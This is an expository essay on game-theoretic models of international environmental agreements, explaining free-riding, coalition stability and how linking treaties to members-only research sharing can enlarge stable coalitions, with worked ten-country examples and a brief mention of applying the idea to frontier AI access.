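# Tying environmental agreements to shared research: the coalition model and its use for frontier AI access

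## Why few countries join an agreement that benefits everyone

An international environmental agreement is a treaty to limit some harm that crosses borders, such as ozone depletion or the build-up of greenhouse gases. Since the early 1990s, economists have used game theory to study how many countries will sign such a treaty and keep to it. They usually conclude that few will, even where every country would gain if all took part. In the 1990s, the economists Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco proposed a remedy, which was to combine the treaty with joint research whose results only the signatories receive. The same reasoning may apply if states offer one another frontier AI access in return for commitments on safety. Frontier AI access means use of the most capable AI models, or of the trained parameters, computing power or research behind them. The remedy can only be understood by comparison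 with the simpler game, in which the treaty offers nothing but a cleaner environment.

Lower global emissions are a public good, a benefit that reaches members and outsiders alike. A country that stays out of a climate treaty gets the same climate as the countries inside it and saves the cost of cutting its own emissions. Economists call this free-riding. No third party can enforce a treaty to prevent it, and Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, treated this lack of enforcement as the essential feature of the problem. Finus (2008), in *Game Theoretic Research on the Design of International Environmental Agreements*, notes that almost every country signed the 1992 Framework Convention on Climate Change, which contained no specific obligations to cut emissions, while only 38 states accepted ceilings on their emissions in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. A club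 good, by contrast, is a benefit that members can keep to themselves. Finus gives NATO, the European Union and the World Trade Organization as examples of agreements that provide one.

### The coalition game

The standard model has two stages. First, *n* countries simultaneously decide whether to sign, and the *k* countries that sign form the coalition. Then every country chooses how much pollution to abate. The members act as one player and choose the abatement levels that maximize the coalition's total payoff, so each member's abatement reflects the benefit to its partners as well as to itself. Each outsider chooses the level that maximizes its own payoff.

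Whether a coalition lasts depends on two payoffs. In the notation of Carraro and Marchiori (2003), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, with *k* for the number of members, P(k) is what a member receives when the coalition has k members (the inside payoff) and Q(k) is what an outsider receives (the outside payoff). A coalition is profitable if its members all do at least as well as they would with no agreement:

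P(k) ≥ P(0)

It is stable if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining, given what the others do:

P(k) ≥ Q(k − 1)

Q(k) > P(k + 1)

The first stability condition uses k − 1 because a country that leaves a coalition of ten becomes an outsider to nine members, who abate less than ten would. The second condition holds automatically for the full coalition of all n countries, since no country remains to join it.

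The stability function is P(k) − Q(k − 1), the payoff inside the coalition minus the payoff outside it. When it is negative, members want to leave. *International Environmental Agreements*, a survey by Carraro and Siniscalco (1997), prints the function as Q(k − 1) − P(k) but still treats a positive value as a sign that nobody wants to defect. The reversed order is a slip that contradicts the survey's own definition of a stable coalition.

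The model makes several simplifying assumptions. All countries are identical, so it can predict how many sign but not which ones. There is only one agreement, and countries that refuse it cannot form another. Any country may join without the consent of existing members, though a coalition that can turn applicants away behaves differently. A country that considers leaving expects all the others to stay. Finus adds that models of this kind also assume that countries that sign do what they promised, and that each government is a single planner who knows the costs and benefits with certainty.

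### Ten identical countries

A made-up example with ten countries shows the incentives, though its numbers describe no actual treaty. Each country receives one unit of benefit for every unit of abatement anywhere in the world and pays a cost equal to half the square of its own abatement. Its marginal cost, the cost of a little more abatement, therefore equals the amount it already abates.

An outsider stops when its marginal cost reaches 1, the benefit to itself, so it abates 1. A member of a coalition of k goes on until the marginal cost equals the benefit to all k members, so it abates k. Total abatement is k² from the members plus 10 − k from the outsiders. With the subscript a for abatement, the payoffs are

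P_a(k) = k² + 10 − k − k²/2 = k²/2 + 10 − k

Q_a(k) = k² + 10 − k − 1/2

| Members (k) | Total abatement | Inside payoff P_a(k) | Outside payoff Q_a(k) | Gain from leaving, Q_a(k − 1) − P_a(k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 10 | – | 9.5 | – |
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 29.5 | 4 |
| 7 | 52 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 12 |
| 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 24 |
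| 10 | 100 | 50 | – | 31.5 |

Every coalition of two or more is profitable, and in the full coalition each country gets 50, compared with 9.5 under no agreement. But only a coalition of three is stable. A fourth member would get 14 by staying and 15.5 by leaving, so it would leave. In a coalition of three, a member gets 11.5 whether it stays or leaves, so stability depends on how ties are treated. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, assume that an indifferent country joins. The condition on leaving has the same effect here, because it only requires staying to be "at least as good". If both stability conditions required a strict gain, as they do in Carraro and Siniscalco's survey, this example would have no stable coalition.

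Three cooperating countries achieve little. They raise the ten countries' combined payoff from 95 to 143, while full cooperation would raise it to 500, so they gain about 12 per cent of the possible improvement. Karp and Simon give the general formula for this share as 12(n − 2)/(n(n − 1)²), where n is the number of countries. The share shrinks quickly as n grows, and for a hundred countries it is roughly a tenth of one per cent.

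The seven outsiders also do better than the three members, with 15.5 each against 11.5. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that this is closer to a game of chicken than to a prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by refusing whatever the others do. A country would rather that others did the work, but if too few of them do, it prefers to help. Joining brings a gain of 0.5 when only one other country is willing to sign, but a loss of 1.5 when three are already inside. So the model predicts that a minority of countries will cooperate.

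### Why leaving pays more as the coalition grows

A country that leaves a coalition of k cuts its abatement from k to 1. Its cost falls from k²/2 to 1/2, a saving of (k² − 1)/2. Against this it loses some of the benefit of abatement. Its own abatement drops by k − 1 units, and each of the k − 1 remaining members, which now has one partner fewer to consider, cuts back by one unit as well. The leaver therefore loses 2(k − 1) units of benefit. Its net gain is

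(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

The leaver's saving grows with the square of the coalition's size, while its loss grows only in proportion to that size. At three members, the two are equal at 4 units each. At ten members, the leaver saves 49.5 and loses 18, for the net gain of 31.5 shown in the table. Leaving a large coalition pays because each member has to do a lot of costly abatement, but when one leaves, each of the others abates only one unit less.

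Karp and Simon split the same calculation into two steps for a country considering joining as the k-th member. First, the country raises its abatement from the outsider's level to that of the existing members. This costs it more than it gains, and in the example the net loss is (k − 2)²/2. Then all k members raise their abatement slightly because the coalition is larger, which gives the newcomer a net gain of 1/2 whatever the coalition's size. The loss from the first step grows with the coalition, so it eventually exceeds the gain from the second, and the country is better off staying out.

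### How far the result depends on the assumptions

When marginal benefits and marginal costs are both linear, the stable coalition has exactly three members however steep the cost curve, so the result does not depend on the example's ten countries or its factor of one half. Barrett found this in 1994, and Karp and Simon confirm it. Carraro and Siniscalco (1993), in *Strategies for the international protection of the environment*, likewise found that stable coalitions exist but tend to include only a fraction of the negotiating countries. Their 1991 working paper of the same title allowed for large stable coalitions where countries affect one another's environment very little, or where the damage from a country's own emissions is nearly separable from the damage from imported ones. But separability can't be enough on its own, because in the ten-country example an outsider's best choice does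 not depend on other countries' abatement, and the coalition still stops at three.

Other cost curves do produce large coalitions, but often when there is little to gain from cooperating. Suppose that abatement costs a constant *c* per unit and that no country can abate more than one unit. Karp and Simon show that the stable coalition is then the smallest one for which abating is worthwhile, so its size is *c* rounded up to a whole number. With ten countries and a cost of 8.5, nine join, because if one left, abating would no longer be worthwhile for the other eight and they would stop. Yet full cooperation would bring each country a net gain of only 1.5. With a cost of 1.5, only two countries join, even though full cooperation would bring each country a net gain of 8.5. Participation thus tends to be lower when there is more to gain, a pattern economists call the paradox of cooperation and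 trace to Barrett's 1994 paper. Later work relied mainly on simulations until *Barrett's paradox of cooperation* (Finus, Furini and Rohrer, 2024) gave a full analytical proof.

The order of moves affects the numbers too. If members choose their abatement before outsiders do, larger coalitions become stable, but Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2022), in *Stable IEAs when countries choose emission and abatement separately*, note that these achieve little improvement in welfare. (In the ten-country example the order makes no difference, since an outsider abates 1 either way.)

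Karp and Simon examine whether this pessimistic result depends on a particular formula for costs. With linear benefits, they prove that a stable coalition never exceeds three members if the marginal cost curve is straight or bends upward, and never exceeds two if it bends upward throughout. If the curve flattens somewhere, however, a coalition of any size can be stable. Standard economic theory allows this, since it requires only that marginal cost not fall, and the curve can flatten when a country switches from one technology to another, such as from gas to solar power.

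For the ten countries, Karp and Simon's formula requires marginal cost to rise as before up to 9 units of abatement and then 64 times more slowly. Each member of the full coalition would now abate 73 units instead of 10 and receive 81.5, exactly what it would get by leaving. A country no longer gains by leaving, because the other nine would each cut their abatement from 73 units to 9. The cost curve has to be very particular, and a coalition of three also remains stable, so countries would not be guaranteed to reach the better outcome. Karp and Simon warn that cost functions of this kind might be hard to design in practice. I think their result shows that coalitions need not be small, but it is not grounds for expecting large ones.

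A simpler way to get more countries to join is to ask less of each member. The standard game assumes that members cooperate fully. Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long (2021), in *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation*, find that the coalition can be large, and can grow over time, if members cooperate only partially. In the ten-country example, suppose each member gives the benefit to every other member a weight of two ninths instead of one. In the full coalition, each country then abates 3 units and receives 25.5. A country that left would also receive 25.5, so all ten stay. The combined payoff is 255, about half of what full cooperation by all ten would bring but well above the 143 from three fully committed members. The shallower treaty keeps this advantage only if its members resist the temptation to deepen it.

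There is less evidence from outside the algebra. Karp and Simon report that laboratory experiments moderately support the prediction of low participation in the simplest game. Finus describes simulations of climate cooperation among twelve world regions. In these simulations, full cooperation would triple global welfare relative to no cooperation, but no coalition is stable under the standard rules. The regions differ widely in their costs and benefits, so this is not a clean test of the model with identical countries, but the result is consistent with that model's prediction.

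The most influential assumption may be how a country expects the others to respond if it leaves. *Co-operation vs. Free Riding in International Environmental Affairs* (Tulkens, 1997) contrasts the thesis that only small coalitions are stable with a rival thesis, drawing on cooperative game theory, that the full coalition can be stable. In one common version of the rival approach, the remaining members stop cooperating as soon as any country leaves. The payoff to a country leaving the full coalition of ten would then fall from 50 to 9.5, so no country would leave. Finus objects that a theory with such a strong punishment built in cannot explain why global environmental cooperation is so difficult. The punishment is also hard to believe in the example, because the nine remaining countries would get 41.5 each by continuing to cooperate and 9.5 each by disbanding.

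If one country left the full coalition, others might follow until only three members remained. The first to leave would then get at most 15.5 instead of the 50 it had as a member, so it would stay if it foresaw this. Carraro and Siniscalco acknowledge that the full coalition can be an equilibrium when countries look ahead in this way. In the standard game, each member instead assumes that the other nine would stay, so it compares the 50 it gets in the full coalition with the 81.5 it would get by leaving.

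## How sharing research with members only enlarges the stable coalition

In the ten-country example, a member of the full coalition gains 31.5 by leaving. Carraro and Siniscalco (1995), in *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements*, proposed to make leaving less attractive through linkage, which means offering two agreements only as a package, so that a country that refuses one loses both. They linked an environmental treaty to a research agreement. Countries gain from both but want to leave only the treaty. The paper later became a chapter in *International Environmental Negotiations* (1997), edited by Carraro.

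### The model of Carraro and Siniscalco

*Sharing R&D Investments in Cleaner Technologies to Mitigate Climate Change* (El-Sayed and Rubio, 2013) is a later paper that describes the model. Each country has one polluting firm, and all the firms sell on a single world market in which each is large enough to affect the price. Governments first decide whether to sign the agreement. Those that sign then jointly set an emission target for their firms and decide how much research the firms exchange, while every other government acts for itself. Finally, all the firms choose their research and output at the same time, each in its own interest.

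Research makes a firm's production both cheaper and cleaner. Suppose a firm does an amount *x* of research itself and can make use of an amount *y*. For a member,

y = x + β × (the research of all other members)

where β lies between 0 and 1 and is the share of a partner's research that a member can use. For an outsider, y is simply x. Carraro and Siniscalco set the outsiders' spillover, the benefit they draw from research done elsewhere, at zero, which makes the research a pure club good. (Partial leakage changes the result, and in their 1997 survey Carraro and Siniscalco ask only that spillovers to outsiders be low.) A firm's emissions are (θ − y) times its output, where θ is the pollution per unit of output before any research. The cost of research rises with the square of the amount, so each further unit costs more than the one before.

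Members share their research and avoid duplicating it, but they do not decide together how much of it to do. Rubio (2015), in *Sharing R&D Investments in Breakthrough Technologies to Control Climate Change*, points this out, and El-Sayed and Rubio's own results show why it matters. In their model, countries negotiate only about research, and each sets its own emissions. If the agreement obliges members only to share what they find, all countries join, however many there are. If members also choose their research spending jointly, at most six stay. Under joint spending, each member has to invest for its partners' benefit as well as its own, and some of the benefit reaches outsiders, so the temptation to free-ride returns. However, the agreement that everyone joins captures only a small percentage of what full cooperation could bring. Carraro and Siniscalco's research agreement holds together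 partly because its members have to do so little, and the demanding obligations are all in the environmental half of the package.

The firms compete in quantities: each decides how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. Carraro and Marchiori explain that a member gains twice from shared research in such a market. Its costs fall, and because they are lower than an outsider's, it also takes a larger share of sales.

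A made-up market shows how large the second effect can be. Ten firms with equal costs each sell 11 units, and the price drops by 1 for every additional unit sold. Five of the firms then share research that lowers their cost per unit by 11. Each member now sells 17 units, and each outsider sells 6. Profit equals the square of the quantity sold, so before research costs, a member's profit rises from 121 to 289 and an outsider's falls from 121 to 36. A country that refuses the package misses the members' gain and also loses customers to them. This advantage over outsiders shrinks as the coalition grows, and it vanishes once all ten firms are inside.

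Carraro and Siniscalco used this model to give a numerical example in which the full coalition is stable. The example shows that linkage can keep every country in the coalition, but not how often it would. Rubio adds that they did not evaluate how much the countries gain from cooperating. This omission matters because large coalitions in this literature often have little to gain.

### When a linked coalition holds

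Carraro and Marchiori's version of the logic does not depend on firms or markets. In a research agreement with k members, a member receives P_t(k) and an outsider receives Q_t(k). The corresponding payoffs from an abatement agreement are P_a(k) and Q_a(k). Carraro and Marchiori assume that a country's payoffs from the two agreements add up.

If the two agreements are separate, a country has four options. It can sign both, sign neither, or sign either one alone. The most attractive option is often to share in the research and leave the abatement to others. Linkage removes that option, so a country must take the whole package or stay out of both agreements. A member of a linked coalition of k stays if

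P_a(k) + P_t(k) ≥ Q_a(k − 1) + Q_t(k − 1)

Moving the abatement terms to one side and the research terms to the other gives

P_t(k) − Q_t(k − 1) ≥ Q_a(k − 1) − P_a(k)

The right-hand side is the gain from free-riding on abatement, which is the last column of the table in the previous section. The left-hand side is the research advantage of membership, the difference between what a country gets from the research as a member and what it would still get after leaving. The linked coalition holds as long as the research advantage is at least as large as the gain from free-riding. As before, a stable coalition must also leave no outsider wanting to join:

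Q_a(k) + Q_t(k) > P_a(k + 1) + P_t(k + 1)

Research affects these conditions only through the difference between what members and outsiders gain from it. If outsiders receive the research too, the two research terms almost cancel, so even very valuable research does almost nothing for the coalition. A modest benefit can be enough if outsiders get none of it and the coalition is not too large.

### Why the linked coalition cannot outgrow the research club

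The research club is the coalition that would form if countries negotiated about research alone. Carraro and Marchiori prove that the linked coalition is never larger than this club. In the proof, k_a is the size of the stable coalition for abatement alone, k_t the size of the research club, and k_u the size of the linked coalition.

Suppose that linkage works, so that k_u is larger than k_a. Any coalition larger than k_a gives its members a reason to leave the abatement agreement, and therefore

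Q_a(k_u − 1) − P_a(k_u) > 0

Since the linked coalition is stable, its research advantage is at least this large, so it is positive too:

P_t(k_u) − Q_t(k_u − 1) > 0

A club of k_u countries sharing only research would therefore lose no members either. Since k_t is the largest size at which that is true, k_u cannot exceed k_t.

In the last step, Carraro and Marchiori infer the conclusion directly from the positive research advantage, which is safe if the advantage turns negative only once as the club grows. Research that needs a critical mass could behave differently. Three countries might manage a small project and eight a large one, while a group of five or six gained nothing from its extra members. A research-only club might then stay at three, but a linked coalition of eight could still hold. The result is correct if k_t means the largest research club that no member wants to leave, whether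 or not countries would reach that size on their own.

So research cooperation that attracts only four countries cannot sustain a climate coalition of ten, however much the ten want a climate treaty. Research coalitions are sometimes small. *Endogenous Formation of Research Coalitions with Spillovers* (Yi 1998) studied identical firms that form research coalitions when much of the knowledge leaks out. A coalition of all the firms would have been best for society, but because of free-riding it was rarely an equilibrium, whether or not members could turn applicants away. Yi's firms set their research budgets jointly, unlike Carraro and Siniscalco's. El-Sayed and Rubio found that free-riding was also an obstacle when countries set their research budgets jointly.

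This result, which Carraro and Marchiori call Proposition 1, also shows that linkage may lead some countries that would have joined a separate research club to stay out and lose access to the research. That loss matters once countries vote on whether to link.

### Ten countries that share research

The ten-country example needs only one addition. Each member gains an amount *r* from the research of every other member, and outsiders gain nothing. (A country has its own research whether it joins or not, so that part cancels out.) The research payoffs are

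P_t(k) = r(k − 1)

Q_t(k) = 0

The abatement half of the example is unchanged and is standard in this literature. Carraro (1998), in *Beyond Kyoto*, prints a table of payoffs for six countries, and the example's formulas give the same numbers after subtracting what each country would get with no agreement.

The gain from free-riding on abatement was (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, so a member stays in the linked coalition if

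r(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

Dividing both sides by k − 1 leaves r ≥ (k − 3)/2, or

k ≤ 3 + 2r

An outsider deciding whether to join makes the same comparison with k + 1 in place of k. Countries therefore keep joining until the coalition has 3 + 2r members, rounded down, or includes all ten countries.

| Value of each partner's research (r) | Members in the stable coalition | Total abatement | Research gain per member | Inside payoff | Outside payoff |
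|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | 0 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 22 | 1.5 | 15.5 | 21.5 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 4 | 21.5 | 29.5 |
| 2 | 7 | 52 | 12 | 39.5 | 51.5 |
| 3 | 9 | 82 | 24 | 65.5 | 81.5 |
| 3.5 | 10 | 100 | 31.5 | 81.5 | – |

When r = 1, a member of a coalition of five gets 17.5 from abatement and 4 from its four partners' research, 21.5 in all. If it left, it would get 21.5 from abatement as an outsider to a coalition of four and nothing from research. It is therefore indifferent, and an indifferent country stays. A sixth member would get 22 from abatement and 5 from research, 27 in all, but it already gets 29.5 as an outsider to the coalition of five, so it does not join. The tie occurs because r is exactly 1. At r = 1.1, a member of the coalition of five gets 21.9 and strictly prefers to stay.

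Each new member adds the same amount, r, to what a country would lose by leaving. The gain from free-riding grows faster, roughly with the square of the coalition's size. Sharing research therefore raises the coalition size at which a country gains by leaving, and the full coalition is stable only if there are too few countries to reach that size.

Outsiders are still better off than members in every row that has outsiders, so linkage doesn't remove the free-rider's advantage. At r = 2, the three countries outside get 51.5 each and the seven members get 39.5 each. The members stay because a country that left would face a coalition of only six and get 39.5, the same as it gets by staying.

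The research has to be valuable relative to the environmental benefit. In the example, full cooperation on abatement raises each country's payoff from 9.5 to 50, a gain of 40.5. The research that holds this coalition together is worth 31.5 to each member, more than three-quarters of that gain. For n countries the fraction is (n − 3)/(n − 1), or about 98 per cent with a hundred countries. To keep everyone in a large and ambitious treaty, the research must therefore be worth almost as much to each country as the treaty itself. A minor programme of joint research would add a member or two at best.

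The example also assumes that outsiders never pool research among themselves. At r = 1 there are five members and five outsiders. If the outsiders could share research with each other, they could do so without taking on any extra abatement. A member that left to join them would have five research partners instead of four, and its payoff would rise from 21.5 to 26.5, so it would have reason to leave. No linked coalition would be stable at r = 1. The full coalition at r = 3.5 doesn't have this problem, because a single country that leaves has nobody outside to share with. The incentive to join a rival club weakens as the linked coalition grows, because a member that leaves gives up more research partners inside and finds fewer outside.

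Simulations built on economic data give mixed results. *Technology Spillovers and Stability of International Climate Coalitions* (Nagashima and Dellink, 2007) divided the world into twelve regions and checked the stability of 4,084 possible coalition structures. When no knowledge was reserved for members, thirteen coalitions were stable, twelve of them pairs. When members also received knowledge from one another, the same thirteen remained stable and only one was added, made up of Japan, the fifteen countries in the European Union before its 2004 enlargement, and a group of fast-growing Asian economies. The paper concluded that spillovers help agreements between two regions but cannot overcome free-riding in larger ones, and this held under different assumptions about how knowledge spreads.

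Their inducement was weak, though. They had little data on the strength of the spillovers and assumed a moderate effect. Shared knowledge in their model also only makes abatement cheaper, whereas in Carraro and Siniscalco's it lowers the cost of producing goods too. Their test may therefore correspond to a small r in the ten-country example. El-Sayed and Rubio name three other simulation studies, published between 2004 and 2011, that support adding technology to a climate agreement or replacing emission targets with it, but they judge the overall evidence inconclusive.

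### Side payments, trade sanctions and exchanged concessions

Members can also pay outsiders to join a treaty. Carraro and Siniscalco showed in 1993 that with identical countries this works only if some of them are committed to staying in. In the example without research, four members get 14 each, or 56 together. Any one of them would get 15.5 by leaving, so keeping all four would take 62, which is more than they have to divide. If the original three could bind themselves to stay, they could give the fourth country its 15.5 and keep 13.5 each, up from the 11.5 they had before. But each of the three would then get more by leaving, so only the commitment keeps them in. Side payments redistribute a fixed total among the members, whereas shared research increases that total.

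The requirement can weaken when countries differ. Carraro simulated five negotiating regions and found that payments could expand a coalition of Japan, North America and the European Union without any commitment under one rule for dividing the gains, but not under another. Buchner, Carraro and colleagues (2002) observe in *Back to Kyoto?* that climate negotiators hardly ever use such payments. The money must come in advance, which tempts payers to understate their expected gains and recipients to overstate their expected losses.

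Trade sanctions lower the payoff outside the coalition instead of raising the payoff inside it. Buchner and colleagues describe how Barrett, in papers from 1995 and 1997, linked environmental protection to trade liberalization so that free-riders would face sanctions. William Nordhaus later simulated tariffs on countries that stay out of a climate agreement and, according to Sartzetakis (2018), found a large stable coalition with high abatement.

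In the stability condition, a penalty on outsiders has the same effect as a research advantage of equal size. In the example, a penalty of 31.5 would keep all ten countries in the coalition, just as research worth 31.5 does, but each country would receive 50 under the threat of the penalty and 81.5 with the shared research. Members might not carry out either threat, because a tariff also harms the country that imposes it, and shutting a country out of joint research means losing that country's research.

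Carraro and Siniscalco's own model is somewhere between the two. Members' firms take sales from outsiders' firms, so a country that stays out of a successful research agreement can end up worse off than with no agreement. In the ten-country example, outsiders only miss out on the benefits of the research, so the inducement is purely a reward.

An older use of linkage is the exchange of concessions between countries with different priorities. Carraro and Marchiori credit Folmer, van Mouche and Ragland (1993) and Cesar and de Zeeuw (1996) with bringing it into the economics of environmental agreements. Suppose that country A would gain 5 and country B would lose 3 under one treaty, and that the reverse holds for another. The two countries would not both sign either treaty alone, but each gains 2 if they sign the pair. Such an exchange would not help the ten identical countries, because every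 coalition of two or more is already profitable for them. Their problem is free-riding, and a second issue helps with that only if members can withhold its benefits from countries that leave.

Real packages can combine these motives, since a country may value the shared research highly and care little about the pollution. Bargaining over several issues at once also makes agreement harder to reach, a point stressed by Tollison and Willett (1979) and Sebenius (1983), whom Carraro and Marchiori name as pioneers of linkage in general.

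### What the result needs

In the ten-country example, a coalition of all ten is stable at r = 3.5 on these premises:

1. Each member's research is worth enough to its partners. In a coalition of k countries, r must be at least (k − 3)/2.
2. Outsiders get none of the shared research, by leakage, purchase or imitation.
3. Countries that stay out do not form a research club of their own. Smaller linked coalitions depend on this even more than the full coalition does.
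4. A club of the same size that shared only research would not lose members.
5. The tenth member's research is worth as much to its partners as the second member's.
6. Payoffs from the two agreements add up, so sharing research does not change what abatement costs or what it is worth.
7. Countries have the same costs and benefits, and they value one another's research equally.
8. Members shut out a country that refuses to abate, although each of them thereby loses research worth r.
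9. The countries treat the package as indivisible, and no member makes a separate research deal with an outsider.
10. A country that considers leaving expects all the others to stay.
11. Members do the abatement and share the research they promised. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, treats compliance as a condition separate from participation, and notes that the convention on trade in endangered species has seen over 300 infractions a year.

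## How much research must stay inside, and what it must be for

The linked coalition of ten at r = 3.5 depends on outsiders getting none of the shared research. In practice, research is hard to contain because people change jobs, firms copy products and patents expire. Rubio considers some spread to non-signatories inevitable. The example also assumes that sharing research leaves the cost of abatement unchanged, although research attached to a climate treaty would normally aim to reduce that cost. If either assumption fails, the stable coalition can be much smaller, and cheaper abatement can have this effect even if no knowledge leaks.

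### Excludability and its threshold

Carraro and Marchiori use γ (gamma) for the degree of excludability, the share of the research benefit that outsiders do not get. It runs from 0 for a public good to 1 for a pure club good. They say that γ for research depends on whether inventors can patent their innovations and on how long and how widely the patents apply.

A delay can be expressed in the same terms. If a technique stays equally useful for ten years and outsiders obtain it two years after members do, they miss a fifth of its value and γ is 0.2. (The same conversion would work for an estimate of how far outsiders lag behind in AI.)

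Carraro and Marchiori also define a threshold, γ°. It is the degree of excludability at which a member of a research club of all n countries would be exactly as well off if it left:

P_t(n) = Q_t(n − 1)

Every country wants to join the research club at or above this threshold, but below it some prefer to stay out because so much of the benefit reaches outsiders. The linked coalition cannot be larger than the research club, so below the threshold a treaty linked to the research cannot include every country either.

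The threshold depends on what membership requires. In El-Sayed and Rubio's model, an agreement only to share results has a threshold of practically zero, since every country joins as long as outsiders miss even a small part of the research. When members also set their spending jointly, the agreement holds no more than six countries, however much of the research outsiders miss.

Reaching the threshold is enough to fill a club that only shares research. When membership is tied to an environmental treaty, the benefits of joining must also outweigh what a country gains by free-riding on others' abatement, which usually requires keeping more of the research exclusive to members.

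### Leaky research in the ten-country example

To allow for leakage in the example, suppose that each member still gains r from the research of every other member, while an outsider gains (1 − γ)r from the research of each member. With k members, the research payoffs are

P_t(k) = r(k − 1)

Q_t(k) = (1 − γ)rk

A country that leaves a coalition of k goes on receiving (1 − γ)r from each of its k − 1 former partners. Its research advantage from staying is therefore

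P_t(k) − Q_t(k − 1) = γr(k − 1)

The gain from free-riding on abatement is still (k − 1)(k − 3)/2, so a member stays if

γr(k − 1) ≥ (k − 1)(k − 3)/2

k ≤ 3 + 2γr

The stable coalition has 3 + 2γr members, rounded down and capped at all ten countries. The formula stays the same if outsiders' research leaks at the same rate, because a country would receive that leakage whether or not it joined.

With r = 5, the results are as follows.

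| Excludability (γ) | Members in the stable coalition | Total abatement | Inside payoff | Outside payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 16 | 21.5 | 30.5 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 30 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 66 | 69 | 85.5 |
| 0.7 | 10 | 100 | 95 | – |

In the full coalition, the research brings each country 45, more than the 40.5 each would gain from full cooperation on abatement. Yet at γ = 0 the research adds no members, because a country that leaves loses none of it. At γ = 0.7 all ten countries take part, and tighter secrecy would achieve nothing more. A full coalition has no outsiders to withhold research from, so excludability matters only through what a country would lose if it left.

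Excludability and value affect the size of the coalition only through their product, γr. If research is worth 10 per partner and outsiders miss a fifth of that value, γr is 2 and the stable coalition has seven countries. Research worth 2 per partner with no leakage produces a coalition of the same size. Keeping all ten countries requires a γr of at least 3.5, so research worth 35 per partner would be enough even if nine-tenths of its value leaked.

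With the valuable but leaky research, a coalition of seven gives each member 87.5 and each outsider 107.5. With the modest but well-guarded research, they get 39.5 and 51.5. For a given coalition size, every country prefers the more valuable research.

Because the coalition's size depends on the product of r and γ, stricter secrecy helps only if it raises excludability (γ) by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of each partner's research (r). Suppose that r = 5 and γ = 0.5, which supports eight members. If stricter controls raise γ to 0.7 but hamper collaboration so that r drops to 3.5, the product falls from 2.5 to 2.45 and the coalition loses a member.

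When much of the research leaks to outsiders, linkage can leave countries worse off overall than separate negotiations would. If the ten countries negotiated research and abatement separately at r = 5, all of them would join the research club and gain 45 each, while three would join the abatement treaty. Their combined payoff would be 593. With linkage at γ = 0.2, only five countries share research, and the combined payoff is 435. Linkage does better only from γ = 0.4, where seven countries join and the combined payoff is 620. Carraro and Marchiori describe this trade-off between a larger environmental coalition and a smaller research club.

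### Research on productivity and research on abatement

In *Research cooperation and international standards in a model of coalition stability*, Lessmann and Edenhofer (2011) compared research that makes an economy more productive with research that makes abatement cheaper. They found that sharing productivity research does more to raise both participation in a climate treaty and the treaty's environmental effect.

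Lessmann and Edenhofer (2008) had presented the model at a conference under the same title. Each country produces goods from capital and labour and divides its output among consumption, ordinary investment, research that makes labour more productive, and investment that lowers emissions per unit of output. Emissions accumulate in the atmosphere, raise the temperature and reduce output in every country. Each country plans to maximize its welfare over time, and the members of a coalition cooperate.

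Lessmann and Edenhofer then let members benefit from one another's research, which was on productivity in one version of the model and on abatement technology in the other. They varied the strength of this spillover, measured by the percentage gain in consumption it brings, and checked which coalitions were stable. Full cooperation was stable when spillovers were strong enough, and productivity research was the stronger incentive to cooperate.

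Shared productivity research raises only the inside payoff, because it doesn't make outsiders' workers more productive. Shared abatement research also raises the inside payoff, but it leads members to emit less, which reduces climate damage for outsiders too. This raises the outside payoff and cancels part of the incentive to join.

Productivity research raises output, which also raises emissions, other things being equal. In this model, it still helped the environment more than research aimed directly at cutting emissions, because it drew more countries into the treaty.

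### Cheaper abatement in the ten-country example

In a variant of the ten-country example, this effect is strong enough to keep the coalition from growing beyond five countries. The variant drops the separate benefit r, and shared research reduces the cost of abatement instead. An outsider still pays x²/2 to abate *x* units. A member pays x²/2 divided by 1 + ρ(k − 1), where ρ (rho) measures how much each partner's research contributes. No knowledge leaks to outsiders.

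A member now abates k(1 + ρ(k − 1)) units, which is the point where its marginal cost equals the benefit to all k members. Comparing its payoff with what it would get by leaving gives the condition for staying:

k − 3 + ρ(k² − 6k + 4) ≤ 0

Without useful research, ρ is 0 and the coalition has three members. A fourth joins once ρ reaches 0.25, and a fifth once it reaches 2. The left-hand side is 3 + 4ρ for a coalition of six and larger for bigger coalitions, so it is positive for every ρ. The coalition therefore never exceeds five members, no matter how good the research is or how well they guard it.

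At ρ = 2, each of the five members abates 45 units at a ninth of the original cost. Members abate so much more that each one's total cost rises from 12.5 to 112.5. Compared with a coalition of five without shared research, each member is still better off by 100. Each outsider is better off by 200, even though it receives none of the research, because it benefits from the extra abatement without paying for it.

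In this variant, members can keep the knowledge entirely to themselves, but they cannot exclude outsiders from most of its benefits. Carraro and Marchiori's γ measures the excludability of benefits, so a research programme could keep all its knowledge secret and still have a low γ.

The variant gives a more pessimistic result than Lessmann and Edenhofer's model because its members use cheaper abatement only to abate more. If members had a fixed target, cheaper technology would save them money, and outsiders would gain nothing from the saving. Abatement research can therefore work much like productivity research when it lowers the cost of abatement that members would have done anyway.

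Lessmann and Edenhofer also find that a threat to restrict research to the coalition is credible for productivity research but not for research into cleaner technology. Members have a reason to share cleaner technology with an outsider because they benefit when its emissions fall. In the ten-country example, each additional unit that an outsider abates is worth 1 to each member.

### Adding technology standards

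In 2003, Scott Barrett proposed combining joint research with international technology standards. The research would supply better technologies, and the standards would require countries to use them. Lessmann and Edenhofer tested this by adding a limit on emissions per unit of output. They assumed that every country adopts the standard, including those outside the coalition, reasoning that standards are easier to agree on than abatement. Once many countries use a technology, it becomes cheaper and more useful to the rest, and a standard can also act as an implicit trade ban.

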